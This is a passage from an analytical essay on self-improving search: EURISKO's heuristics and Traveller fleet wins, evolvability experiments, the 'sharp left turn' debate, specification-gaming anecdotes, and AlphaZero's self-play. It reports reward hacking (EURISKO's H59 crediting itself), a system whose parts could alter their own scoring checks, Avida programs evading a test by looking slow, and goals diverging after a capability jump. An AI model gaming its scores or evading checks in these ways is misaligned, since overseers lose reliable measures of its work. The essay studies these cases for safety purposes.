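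This changed the improver itself, because it affected how EURISKO would edit heuristics from then on. The change was small, since it ruled out one kind of bad edit without suggesting a good one.

Some heuristics produced new heuristics. R22 looked for pairs of slots that could hold the same kind of thing and generated a rule recommending cases where the two were equal. For functions with two inputs, it produced the rule "try giving the function the same input twice", which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. R26 also applied to itself. It tended to set off a lot of slow work, so EURISKO made a version that ran only when computing time was plentiful. The new version's Worth rose as the original's fell, and EURISKO eventually archived the original.

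But AM had already used the rule about giving a function the same input twice, as well as at least two other heuristics that Lenat derives from more general ones. These examples show that EURISKO could generate good heuristics, but not that it could find ones its author didn't already have. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory.

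The best evidence that new heuristics improved the search comes from a simulation of biological evolution. EURISKO recorded which changes tended to occur together in improved animals, then made those changes together in later generations. One offspring had thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. Lenat reports that the animals improved quickly with such heuristics and hardly at all with random mutation. This is a crude version of the coordinated change that Yudkowsky thought blind evolution could not make, and EURISKO produced it from correlations alone, without any account of why fur and fat go together. But Lenat gives no figures for the comparison, and the comparison doesn't show whether later heuristics were better than earlier ones at producing new heuristics.

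### The fleet tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a competition based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. The battles involved little tactical skill, so the better design usually won. Each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly 10 possible values each, or something like 10^50 possible designs.

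The game's designers had modelled the problem on a computer and concluded that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships. Most entrants brought similar fleets, and Lenat gave EURISKO one to start from. He also entered 146 units by hand to describe the game.

The search began as hill-climbing. EURISKO made random changes to a fleet and simulated a battle, which took 2 to 30 minutes. It then compared the winning and losing designs, wrote rules that would have picked the winner, and used those rules to guide later changes. If fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, EURISKO treated this as a local peak and tried a very different design. Over 1,300 hours of computing, the designs moved towards more and smaller ships, heavier armour and many small weapons.

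The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed 5 of the enemy's 20. After the second exchange it had 70 ships left to the enemy's 11, and after the fourth it had 46 to the enemy's 1.

The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that was too agile for ordinary weapons to hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a beaten fleet. The rules allowed a losing player to leave such a ship in the front line, withdraw the rest for repairs, and effectively start the battle again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered. Nobody on the project had played the game before the tournament.

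The organisers changed the rules for 1982, banning repairs among other things. Many of EURISKO's designs became useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still applied. One was that the best choice was usually close to an extreme but not quite at it. EURISKO used this to design a ship with powerful weapons and practically no defence. Most of the new fleet was fast and unarmoured, the opposite of the year before, and EURISKO won again. According to LessWrong's entry on EURISKO, the organisers announced the changes only a week before the contest, and later told Lenat they would cancel the tournament if he entered again.

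The designs surprised the people who wrote the rules. EURISKO found, for example, that damage to a crew reduced it to the next power of ten below its current size. So it designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, and the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that these discoveries were loopholes with little application to real naval warfare. He thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped, because it started with few assumptions about what a fleet should look like.

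The tournaments are weaker evidence of what the program could do alone, because after each night's run Lenat removed heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for winning and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won without the other. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the rest and caught errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of computing time. He didn't compare these runs with unsupervised ones, so the percentages are his impression.

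### A heuristic that gave itself credit

One of the first heuristics EURISKO generated, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. The researchers were excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. When they monitored it, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared. This is reward hacking, and it required no intention to cheat. EURISKO favoured heuristics with a record of valuable discoveries, so a heuristic could score as well by editing the record as by making discoveries.

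Adding a check might not have solved the problem, because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered the check too. Lenat eventually moved a small amount of code into a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify. EURISKO needed at least one fixed part because a score can guide self-modification only if the system can't change how the score is assigned.

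Another heuristic recommended eliminating every heuristic that the machine had made. EURISKO happened to eliminate that one early on, which solved the problem.

Lenat stored EURISKO's control procedure, the loop that chose topics and tasks, as editable units so that the program could improve it, but its attempts always introduced bugs. EURISKO occasionally improved other parts of its code by swapping one Lisp function for a faster one, though most of these swaps also caused errors.

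### How far the notation carried the results

Lenat came to think that AM had succeeded partly by luck. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, and many useful mathematical ideas have very short definitions in it. A small change to one of these definitions often produces another meaningful idea, as it did when AM deleted a step from the test for equal sets.

Heuristics had no such relationship with Lisp. At first, each one had an "if" slot and a "then" slot, many of which held more than a page of code. When EURISKO applied AM's methods to them, the results were almost always useless or worse. Over several years, the researchers divided the code among dozens of specialised slots. For instance, many heuristics ended by printing something, so the researchers gave printing its own slot. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and simple edits began to produce useful heuristics again.

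In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown give representation a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories, and ask where the meaning of the programs' discoveries lies. If a random edit often produces a sensible result, much of the credit belongs to the notation and to whoever designed it.

This also suggests why such a program would slow down. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its edits succeeded less often. EURISKO would have to keep redesigning its notation to avoid the same problem, which it could do to some extent. When it began designing computer chips, the slot for a device's parts filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, so EURISKO replaced it with separate slots for gates, wires and so on. But Lenat says it rarely created new slots specific to a subject, although he considered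 this one of its most important long-term activities. Ken Haase built a successor called CYRANO at MIT. His 1987 working paper *AM to Cyrano* states that a discovery program must be able to use the concepts it generates as inputs to the same process that generated them.

### Shallow edits or missing knowledge

Lenat's 1983 papers present EURISKO as a success and don't report a general stall. The closest they come is describing one run in which EURISKO gave fleet design its own agenda. That agenda shrank as the program ran out of things to try, and after some days EURISKO merged it back into the agenda for games.

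Yudkowsky argues that EURISKO's changes to itself were too shallow to keep the process going. Some were blind and others came from simple rules, so each improvement led to too few further ones. The H12 episode fits this explanation. EURISKO changed AND to OR because it had a rule for changing connectives, and it had no model of what H12's test was for. The bugs in its control procedure also fit, since changing that code safely required an understanding of programming that EURISKO lacked.

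Another view is that EURISKO lacked knowledge. LessWrong's entry describes it as greatly limited because people had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for each subject, and says this led Lenat to begin Cyc, the common-sense project that Hanson liked. The fleet work supports this view, because Lenat supplied the game's concepts, its rules and a good first fleet. EURISKO never had to learn what kind of world it was in or what counted as winning, so its success is little evidence of whether general modelling and goal pursuit are easy to find.

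Lenat and Brown's explanation overlaps with both. The blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023) quotes a 1983 version of their paper, in which they call the acquisition of knowledge the main bottleneck in building large AI programs. But they argue that this bottleneck comes as much from the difficulty of finding a suitable representation as from the difficulty of getting knowledge from people into the machine. If missing knowledge was the main problem, giving EURISKO more should have restarted its progress, whereas if its edits were too shallow, more knowledge would have produced a longer series of gains before the same slowdown. The shrinking agenda slightly favours Yudkowsky's explanation, because EURISKO ran out of things to try in a subject where it had plenty of knowledge, although it may have already found most of what was worth finding.

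*Let's reimplement EURISKO*, a LessWrong post, found essentially no follow-up work and no argument that the approach was a dead end. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich had similarly called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run the studies needed to explain its successes and failures. EURISKO's tournament win is easier to check than its inner workings. Lenat cites a separate report of the 1981 contest that lists the winning fleet, but the evidence for what happened inside the program is mostly examples he selected himself.

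The source code was missing for decades. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding it in 2023 among Lenat's old Stanford files in a public archive, along with what may be the Traveller material. The GitHub user seveno4 has since published a version, *EURISKO*, that runs on a modern revival of Lenat's programming environment. Lenat ran the fleet search on Xerox machines, so the recovered files may not match the program that won. But researchers should still be able to use them to measure how much EURISKO's self-editing contributed, by running it without a human supervisor, once with its heuristics fixed and once with them free to change.

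## Evolution in nature and in simulation

Natural selection is the only hill-climbing process known to have produced general intelligence. It had no programmer to supply concepts or remove the worst rules, as Lenat did for EURISKO. Human beings are therefore proof that blind search can produce general intelligence, but not that it usually does or that the search itself improved along the way.

### Selection without foresight

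Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. Individuals vary because copying errors, or mutations, change their genes, and because sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents. Offspring inherit those genes, so they tend to resemble their parents. Some variants leave more offspring than others, and their genes become more common. This process doesn't depend on DNA, so it can also happen in a computer, with pieces of code or data in place of genes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes many such experiments.

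None of these ingredients involves foresight. Mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs, and most of those that have an effect are harmful. Inheritance copies bad genes as faithfully as good ones. Selection depends on which organisms reproduce now, not on which traits might be useful later. According to a leading theory, for example, feathers first spread among dinosaurs because they provided insulation, and birds only later used them for flight.

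Evolving populations sometimes escape local peaks where simple hill-climbers get stuck. Richard Lenski, a biologist at Michigan State University, studied this with Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for space and computing time. In about half of his team's populations, programs evolved the ability to check whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, the hardest task in that world, and each population took a different route. Some routes included harmful mutations, and in two cases a mutation halved fitness before a later one completed the function. A strict hill-climber would stop at such a drop, but a population can get past it because it can carry below-average variants for a while.

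### Did evolution improve its own search?

Organisms carry genes for copying and repairing DNA, so evolution can change the mutation rate. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful variation "evolvability". They disagree about whether selection ever favours evolvability directly, or whether evolvability changes only as a side effect of selection for other traits.

Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli* provides some of the best measurements of evolution. It began in 1988 with 12 populations descended from a single strain. Each day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria grow back in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete against their descendants.

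Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 such competitions using nine of the populations. They wanted to know whether fitness, measured by how fast the bacteria grow relative to a competitor, was approaching a ceiling. Earlier work had fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. One levels off at about 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness. The other never levels off, but rises more and more slowly:

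w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% and the curve without one predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, so fitness showed no sign of levelling off.

The improvements did get much harder to find. On the second curve, fitness rises by 46% in the first 10,000 generations and by only another 18% in the next 50,000. The curve fits the growth equation from the seed AI debate, dI/dt = c · I^k, with fitness in place of intelligence and k ≈ −9.5. At that value, every 10% gain in fitness slows further progress by about 60%. This is far from explosive growth, but the bacteria live in an unusually simple and constant environment, and growing quickly on glucose is not much like intelligence.

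Six of the 12 populations evolved defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates, by roughly a hundredfold in the strains researchers had measured. Three of these "mutators" were among the nine populations in the competitions, and each was fitter than all six of the others at every point tested. The probability of that happening by chance at any one point is about 1 in 84. So a change in how the bacteria searched seems to have sped up their progress.

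But selection probably didn't favour the higher mutation rates themselves. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, note that these bacteria never exchange genes, so a mutation that damages DNA repair stays in the same genome as any highly beneficial mutation that arises there, and spreads with it. The rate of new mutations later fell in three of the six mutator populations, and in one of them it returned to about the ancestral level when a further mutation reversed the original defect.

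A higher mutation rate produces more attempts at improvement without making each attempt better, and it also causes more damage. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* (2018) compared four strains with different mutation rates. After 3,000 generations, the strain with the highest rate had gained the least fitness: the gains, from the lowest mutation rate to the highest, were 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.6. The strain that gained the most also started out much less fit than the others, so it may have had more room to improve. The best rate also depends on circumstances. In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* (2017), researchers exposed 20 lines of *E. coli* to rising concentrations of alcohol for about two years. Only eight lines came to tolerate concentrations of 7% or more, which the researchers attribute to greatly raised mutation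 rates. The other 12 repeatedly died out.

Evolution can also make its own search worse. Lehman and colleagues describe a digital experiment in which the mutation rate could evolve. The populations evolved to stop mutating altogether, although conventional wisdom held that an evolving rate would improve the results. Since most mutations do harm, parents that produce exact copies of themselves have fitter offspring on average, and their descendants take over. The population can then no longer adapt. Something similar may happen in nature on a smaller scale. One of Lenski's populations had the lowest fitness at generation 40,000 and then gained the least, although it should have had the most room to improve. He and his colleagues concluded that it had evolved into a region of genetic possibilities with fewer paths to higher fitness.

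Sex also changes the search, because it can combine useful mutations from different lineages in one descendant. When bacteria reproduce only by dividing, lineages with different useful mutations compete, and one usually loses. Maddamsetti and Grant cite experiments in which *E. coli* engineered for constant sexual recombination and higher mutation rates adapted faster than ordinary *E. coli*. This shows that sex can help a population adapt, but not that sex evolved for that reason.

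### Selecting for the ability to evolve

Researchers can deliberately select for evolvability. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) did this with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that has one form that produces cellulose and can grow as a mat on the surface of its liquid, and another that doesn't produce cellulose. They required each lineage to switch repeatedly between the two forms by mutation. If a lineage failed to switch in time, it went extinct and a copy of a surviving lineage replaced it.

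The experiment lasted three years and used four groups of eight lineages. In one group, the winning lineage had a gene that mutations could easily turn off and on. Gaining an extra copy of a seven-letter DNA sequence near the start of the gene shifted how the cell read everything after it, which disabled the gene. Losing the copy restored it. Cells are more likely to make copying mistakes where a sequence repeats, so more copies meant faster switching. The mutation rate at this spot reached about 10,000 times its original level, and the share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. Two other groups evolved a cruder solution, in which they lost part of their DNA repair and their mutation rates rose at least 300-fold throughout the genome.

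The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* quotes Rainey as saying that evolution can gain "what appears to be 'foresight'". The word "appears" is important because the same two challenges alternated throughout the experiment, so what had helped in the past was a reliable guide to what would help next. The experimenters also replaced failed lineages with successful ones, so lineages competed on how well they could evolve as well as on how well their cells grew. A later review, *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, treats the experiment as proof that selection can target evolvability directly. Selection can do this under the experiment's conditions, but Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that biologists generally assume such conditions are rare.

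Evolution may also learn which changes belong together. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that new results formally link evolution to learning theory, which explains how small adjustments can store past experience and use it to guide later behaviour. Suppose selection keeps favouring animals whose front and back legs match. A mutation that makes one set of genes control the growth of both pairs will then tend to spread, and later mutations will lengthen or shorten all four legs together. Development has become modular, because the legs vary as a unit and can change without disturbing the eyes or the liver. EURISKO also recorded which changes go together in its simulated animals, but it kept the record in a separate rule, whereas evolution would keep it in the way the body grows.

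This would also change how much credit blind variation deserves. Watson suggests in *Intelligent design without a creator?* (The Conversation, 2016) that if small steps are enough to produce an eye, earlier evolution may have been "very smart" to find building blocks that make the problem look easy. Lenat came to a similar view of AM, whose random edits worked partly because the Lisp notation suited mathematics. Unlike AM, which used a language people had designed, evolution would have had to find its own notation.

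Digital organisms have shown this kind of learning. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, used Avida to alternate between two environments that rewarded different tasks and penalised each other's. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common program from each population and tested every version of it that differed by one or two instructions, which came to more than three million versions. They counted how many were perfectly adapted to the other environment:

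| How the environment changed | Median number of versions adapted to the other environment |
|---|---|
| It stayed the same | 1 or fewer |
| It switched at random among 64 states | 16 |
| It alternated about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| It alternated about every 30 generations | About 45,800 |

The programs in the last row had evolved to sit close to a boundary, where a random change would often turn a program suited to one environment into one suited to the other. When Kumawat and colleagues also let the mutation rate evolve, it rose in this regime too. The higher rate helped the programs adapt to entirely new environments, and their position near the boundary helped them return to familiar ones. But these results may not generalise. In *The variability of evolvability* (2025), whether simulated populations under the same kind of selection became more evolvable depended on which combinations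 of traits were fit.

Evolution has sometimes improved its own ability to improve, which a fixed learning rule cannot do, but the improvements were mostly narrow. They helped populations readapt faster to conditions they had already met, or increased the number of attempts but also the damage. None of these experiments shows compounding, in which each improvement in the search leads to another.

### The argument from human brains

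In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) repeats his 2008 argument that gains in intelligence need not become exponentially harder. His example is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", but says a more careful analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion. The later steps had enormous practical results, including farming, science and computers.

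A selection effect, which Yudkowsky discusses in a section of his paper, weakens the argument. Any species able to ask how it became intelligent must descend from a lineage in which intelligence evolved. Our ancestry would show a steady rise in intelligence even if life on nearly every other inhabited planet had got stuck at the level of fish. Human history therefore shows that evolution can produce general intelligence, but is weak evidence of how easily it does so.

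Nate Soares of MIRI extended the comparison to the way AI systems learn and to what they might come to want. He called the event he feared the "sharp left turn". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution is a slow optimiser, and it built a much faster one, the human brain.
2. The abilities of humans then grew far faster than evolution could have built them in.
3. Gradient descent might also build something inside a neural network that learns faster than gradient descent does.
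4. The network's abilities would then shoot up within a very short stretch of training.
5. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people use contraception and devote their lives to music or mathematics. An AI's goals might similarly differ from those its developers intended, and safety methods that worked before the jump might fail after it.

### Pope's reply

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) accepts that humans went through something like this, but denies that we can learn anything about AI from it. He points out that animals learn throughout their lives and lose nearly all of it when they die. Only genes pass to the next generation, and they change very slowly. Human culture let people also pass on what they had learned.

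Pope estimates how much faster culture advances than genes. If a brain makes two learning updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of genetic evolution. If only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which Pope thinks is conservative but doesn't measure. Even if his estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would be about 100 times faster.

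On this account, brains became better learners smoothly over a long time, without a sudden jump, and most of what they learned was lost until culture could preserve it. AI developers lose far less of what their models learn, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of small models that they delete after a billion updates each.

The dispute turns largely on which parts of AI development correspond to which parts of human history:

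| In human history | In the sharp left turn argument | In Pope's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' search for better network designs and training settings |
| Learning within a lifetime | Learning by something inside the trained network | Gradient descent |

If Pope's matching is right, developers have already switched from the slow process to the fast one, and no untapped gains remain from that switch. He also argues that even a developer who cared only about performance would have no good reason to build a system whose inner loop used a billion times as much computing power as the outer loop that shapes it. One training method with this two-loop structure used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner loop as in the outer loop, and later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop's computation.

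He makes a similar reply about goals. Each person learns afresh from rewards and surprises in the environment where they grow up, so a city-dweller is not a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into a new environment. Comparing ancient with modern humans is therefore a comparison of two separate training runs, which doesn't show how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change. Evolution also never corrected a person who was learning the wrong things, whereas developers can correct a system as it learns.

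Pope thinks a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems took over AI research or gathered new training data for themselves. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance, because developers can already experiment with small versions of both.

### How well the reply holds up

Pope's explanation does not account for why chimpanzees, which also learn throughout their lives, have not built up a technological culture. Some change in the brains of human ancestors, possibly a small one, must have made accumulation possible. If so, there was still a threshold, but it was in the ability to pass on knowledge rather than in raw learning power. Pope could accept this and say that AI passed the threshold long ago, since a model can train on everything people have written.

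But AI may have a bottleneck of its own. A language model can work out a useful method during a long task and then lose it when the task ends, because its weights stay fixed. Agents that saved such discoveries and shared them widely would accumulate knowledge outside gradient descent, much as people accumulate it outside their genes. Pope's argument gives good reason to expect a smaller jump than the human one, because developers don't discard learning at a rate of a billion to one. It doesn't show that the jump would be small, since even a hundredfold speed-up, a thousandth of his estimate for culture, would be very large.

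His conclusion is also stronger than his argument. He says that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting AI. That is fair for the timing and abruptness of takeoff. But evolution is also the only example of a blind search on a simple score that produced creatures able to model the world and pursue goals unrelated to the score. Studying human ancestors can't settle whether trained networks acquire goals in a similar way, so both sides need evidence from the networks themselves.

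### What digital evolution produced

Nobody can rerun human evolution to see how much of it was luck, but in a computer simulation researchers can choose what to select for, record every generation, and start again with one condition changed. The results have often surprised them.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks and joints driven by simple neural networks. To get them to move across the ground, he selected for average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies instead of limbs and picked up speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted to travel further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed. When he selected for swimming, creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors built up in the simulator's step-by-step calculation of their motion and pushed them through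 the water. After he fixed the bugs, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that respected the laws of physics.

Charles Ofria wanted to use Avida to study how programs become robust to mutation, and for this he needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test gave every program the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs and to copy themselves quickly the rest of the time.

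Ofria then made the test inputs as random as the ordinary ones, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Programs now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and could then outpace its rivals outside it. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors there. Lehman and colleagues liken the programs' behaviour to "playing dead" in front of a predator, but no program had any concept of a test or a reason to deceive. The test removed programs that copied quickly in it, so the fast programs that remained were those that looked slow in the test.

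Adrian Thompson evolved physical circuits on a chip whose connections can be reconfigured. He selected for circuits that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations he had one that did so perfectly. When he disabled parts of the chip that weren't connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse. It apparently relied on subtle electromagnetic effects between parts with no wiring between them. It also depended on quirks of that particular chip and worked only at the temperature of the lab.

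Search does not always favour general abilities, even when researchers try to select for them. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to decide which objects were safe to eat. They changed the safe objects at random every generation, so that each network would have to learn the answer rather than inherit it. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The researchers had presented food and poison alternately, and the networks did the opposite of whatever had last brought them a reward. This trick stopped working once the researchers made the order random. General learning could evolve only if the environment left no easier way to score well.

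An experiment with two-wheeled robots suggests why evolved solutions look strange. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici selected for robots that drove towards a light. They expected the textbook design, in which each light sensor controls the wheel on the opposite side and the robot steers by small corrections, but many robots spun their way to the light instead. They found that a huge range of settings produced spinning, while the textbook design required a delicate balance. Spinning also worked better at high speed and coped better with differences between individual robots. A blind search tends to find the solutions that the most settings produce, rather than the easily understood ones a designer would start from.

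### Unforeseen solutions and mis-specified aims

These surprises are of two kinds. In some, the experimenter asked for the right thing and got it by an unexpected method. In others, the score rewarded something that the experimenter didn't want. Lehman and colleagues' collection contains clear examples of both:

| What the researchers selected for | What emerged | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|
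| Fast walking by a simulated six-legged robot whose feet never touch the ground | The robot flipped over and walked on its elbows | Unforeseen solution |
| Following a trail of food, with no way to sense where it ends | A program counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end | Unforeseen solution |
| A repaired sorting program whose output contains no numbers out of order | The program always returned an empty list | Mis-specified aim |
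| Gentle braking of an aircraft as it lands on a ship | A force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero | Mis-specified aim |
| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | All the atoms occupied the same point | Mis-specified aim |

One way to tell the two kinds apart is by whether the experimenter would accept the result after seeing how it works. The team with the six-legged robot had thought the task impossible and was glad to be wrong. The physicists who wanted new carbon structures corrected their model, got another impossible result, and ended the collaboration. Thompson's circuit belongs partly to each kind. It did exactly what he had selected for, but anyone who needed it to work in a warmer room would have had to select for that as well.

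Simulated evolution can surprise its makers by finding a good solution they did not foresee, or by exploiting a goal they described badly. Only the first kind of surprise shows that blind search can find good designs beyond its makers' understanding. The second matters more for safety, because a more powerful search would be better at finding flaws in how the goal is scored. Badly described goals are the usual source of reward hacking, and they also affect modern loops built around language models.

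Some simulations of evolution have no score to maximize, so their designers have no objective to mis-specify. Tom Ray's Tierra, from 1990, contained programs that copied themselves with errors, and Ray removed only the oldest and those that made the most mistakes. He expected to spend years adjusting it before anything interesting happened, but on the first run that didn't crash, parasites evolved that had lost their own copying code and used their neighbours' instead. The population went on to produce programs immune to the parasites, and others that took over the parasites' computing time, though Ray had set none of these behaviours as a goal.

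### How far the anecdotes go

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 accounts. The people who ran the experiments told the stories themselves and became co-authors, so the accounts are much more reliable than the rumours that had circulated for years. The accounts are strong evidence that evolutionary search can surprise its makers, because a few well-checked cases are enough to show that something can happen.

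These anecdotes can't show how often simulated evolution surprises researchers. The organisers asked for surprises and then chose the best ones, and nobody counted the runs that did what the researchers expected or produced nothing useful. Published papers have the opposite bias, since researchers usually report the experiment that finally worked and leave out the bugs and exploits that came before it. Lehman and colleagues suggest in their abstract that surprise may be "a universal property of all complex evolving systems", a much broader claim than a selected collection can support.

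How surprising a result seems also depends on the observer. Sims's falling creatures seem obvious once explained, and Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes it easy to underrate how unexpected they were. The same paper also reports that experienced researchers get better at predicting what evolution will do, though some results still surprise them. A fairer test would have researchers write down their predictions before each run and then report every result, including the unsurprising ones.

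## AlphaZero and MuZero, improvement under a fixed learning rule

The score of a board game is exact because the rules determine who has won, unlike the scores that researchers write for simulated evolution. Between 2017 and 2019, Google's DeepMind laboratory built three programs that used this score to teach themselves. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. MuZero learned the same three games and 57 Atari video games, without using the rules to plan ahead. All three programs reached superhuman strength within hours or days, under a learning rule that never changed.

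### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each move, which serves as a suggestion of what to play. The other is a value between −1 and 1, which estimates who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017, describe a loop that works roughly as follows:

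1. The network starts with random weights, so its first suggestions are worthless.
2. In each position, a tree search looks ahead, starting from the network's suggestions. It follows 1,600 lines of play, called simulations, and uses the network to judge the position at the end of each.
3. The search returns most often to the moves that turn out well. The number of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, and the program picks its move from these.
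4. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the search's probabilities, and its values move towards the actual results.
6. The better network guides the next search, which finds better moves and so gives the network something better to copy.

### How search improves a suggestion

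Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. Each simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + P × √n / (1 + N)

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, or 0 if there were none. P is the network's probability, N is the number of visits to the move, and n is the number of visits to all the moves together. The second term favours moves that the network likes, but it shrinks as the search visits them. (The real formula multiplies this term by a constant, which is 1 here.)

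To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose simulations always return a value of 0.1 after A, 0.5 after B and 0 after C. The scores are all zero at first, so let the search begin with the network's favourite, A. Some of the later choices look like this:

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B |
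| 4 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.17 | B |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.28 | A |

After ten simulations, A has three visits and B has seven. The search's probabilities are therefore 30% for A and 70% for B, although the network had given A the higher probability. Training might then move the network's probabilities part of the way toward these values, to 45% for A, 50% for B and 5% for the third move. If the search runs again with the updated network, B gets eight of the ten visits.

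C gets no visits in this example, but AlphaGo Zero runs far more simulations and adds random noise to the network's probabilities, so it can also explore neglected moves.

The search improved on the network's suggestion only because the values were right. If B were a losing move that the network overrated, the search would have reinforced a mistake. The program would then lose games after playing B, and training on those results would lower the network's value for B. The loop can correct errors because the rules of the game, not the network, determine who won.

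### What feeds back

The network's current weights affect its later training, because they determine the quality of both the search and the games the network learns from. Everything else stays the same during a run, including the code, the search procedure, the size and layout of the network, and the rule for adjusting the weights.

The network is part of both the improver and the product, so the two are hard to separate. A swap test within Go would probably favour the later version, because a network should learn more from a strong player's games than from a random player's. But the program gets better at playing Go without getting better at learning. When DeepMind moved on to several games, it trained a separate network from random weights for each, so mastering chess did not speed up learning shogi.

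People made the improvements to the learner. AlphaGo Zero's designers gave its network a newer layout than its predecessor's and combined two separate networks into one, neither of which the training loop could have done. Silver and colleagues found that each change was worth about 600 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time.

### Removing human knowledge

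The earlier program AlphaGo had started by imitating human experts. Each of its successors did without something that people had previously supplied:

| Program | What it did without | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-made descriptions of positions | The rules, the symmetries of the board, and search settings tuned for Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The symmetries and nearly all tuning for individual games | The rules |
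| MuZero (2019) | The rules, when planning ahead | A real game to play in, which supplied the results |

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. In a second run, a larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger version than AlphaGo Lee, 89–11. AlphaGo Master had learned partly from human games and beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

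DeepMind also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games. The copy was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard corner sequences and later tended to play variations that nobody had known. It learned surprisingly late about ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early. DeepMind had not foreseen these results, which were discoveries about Go rather than exploits of a flawed scoring rule.

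In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network before it could generate training games. An equally strong network would pass by luck only about one time in 50. AlphaZero dropped this safeguard and updated a single network continuously.

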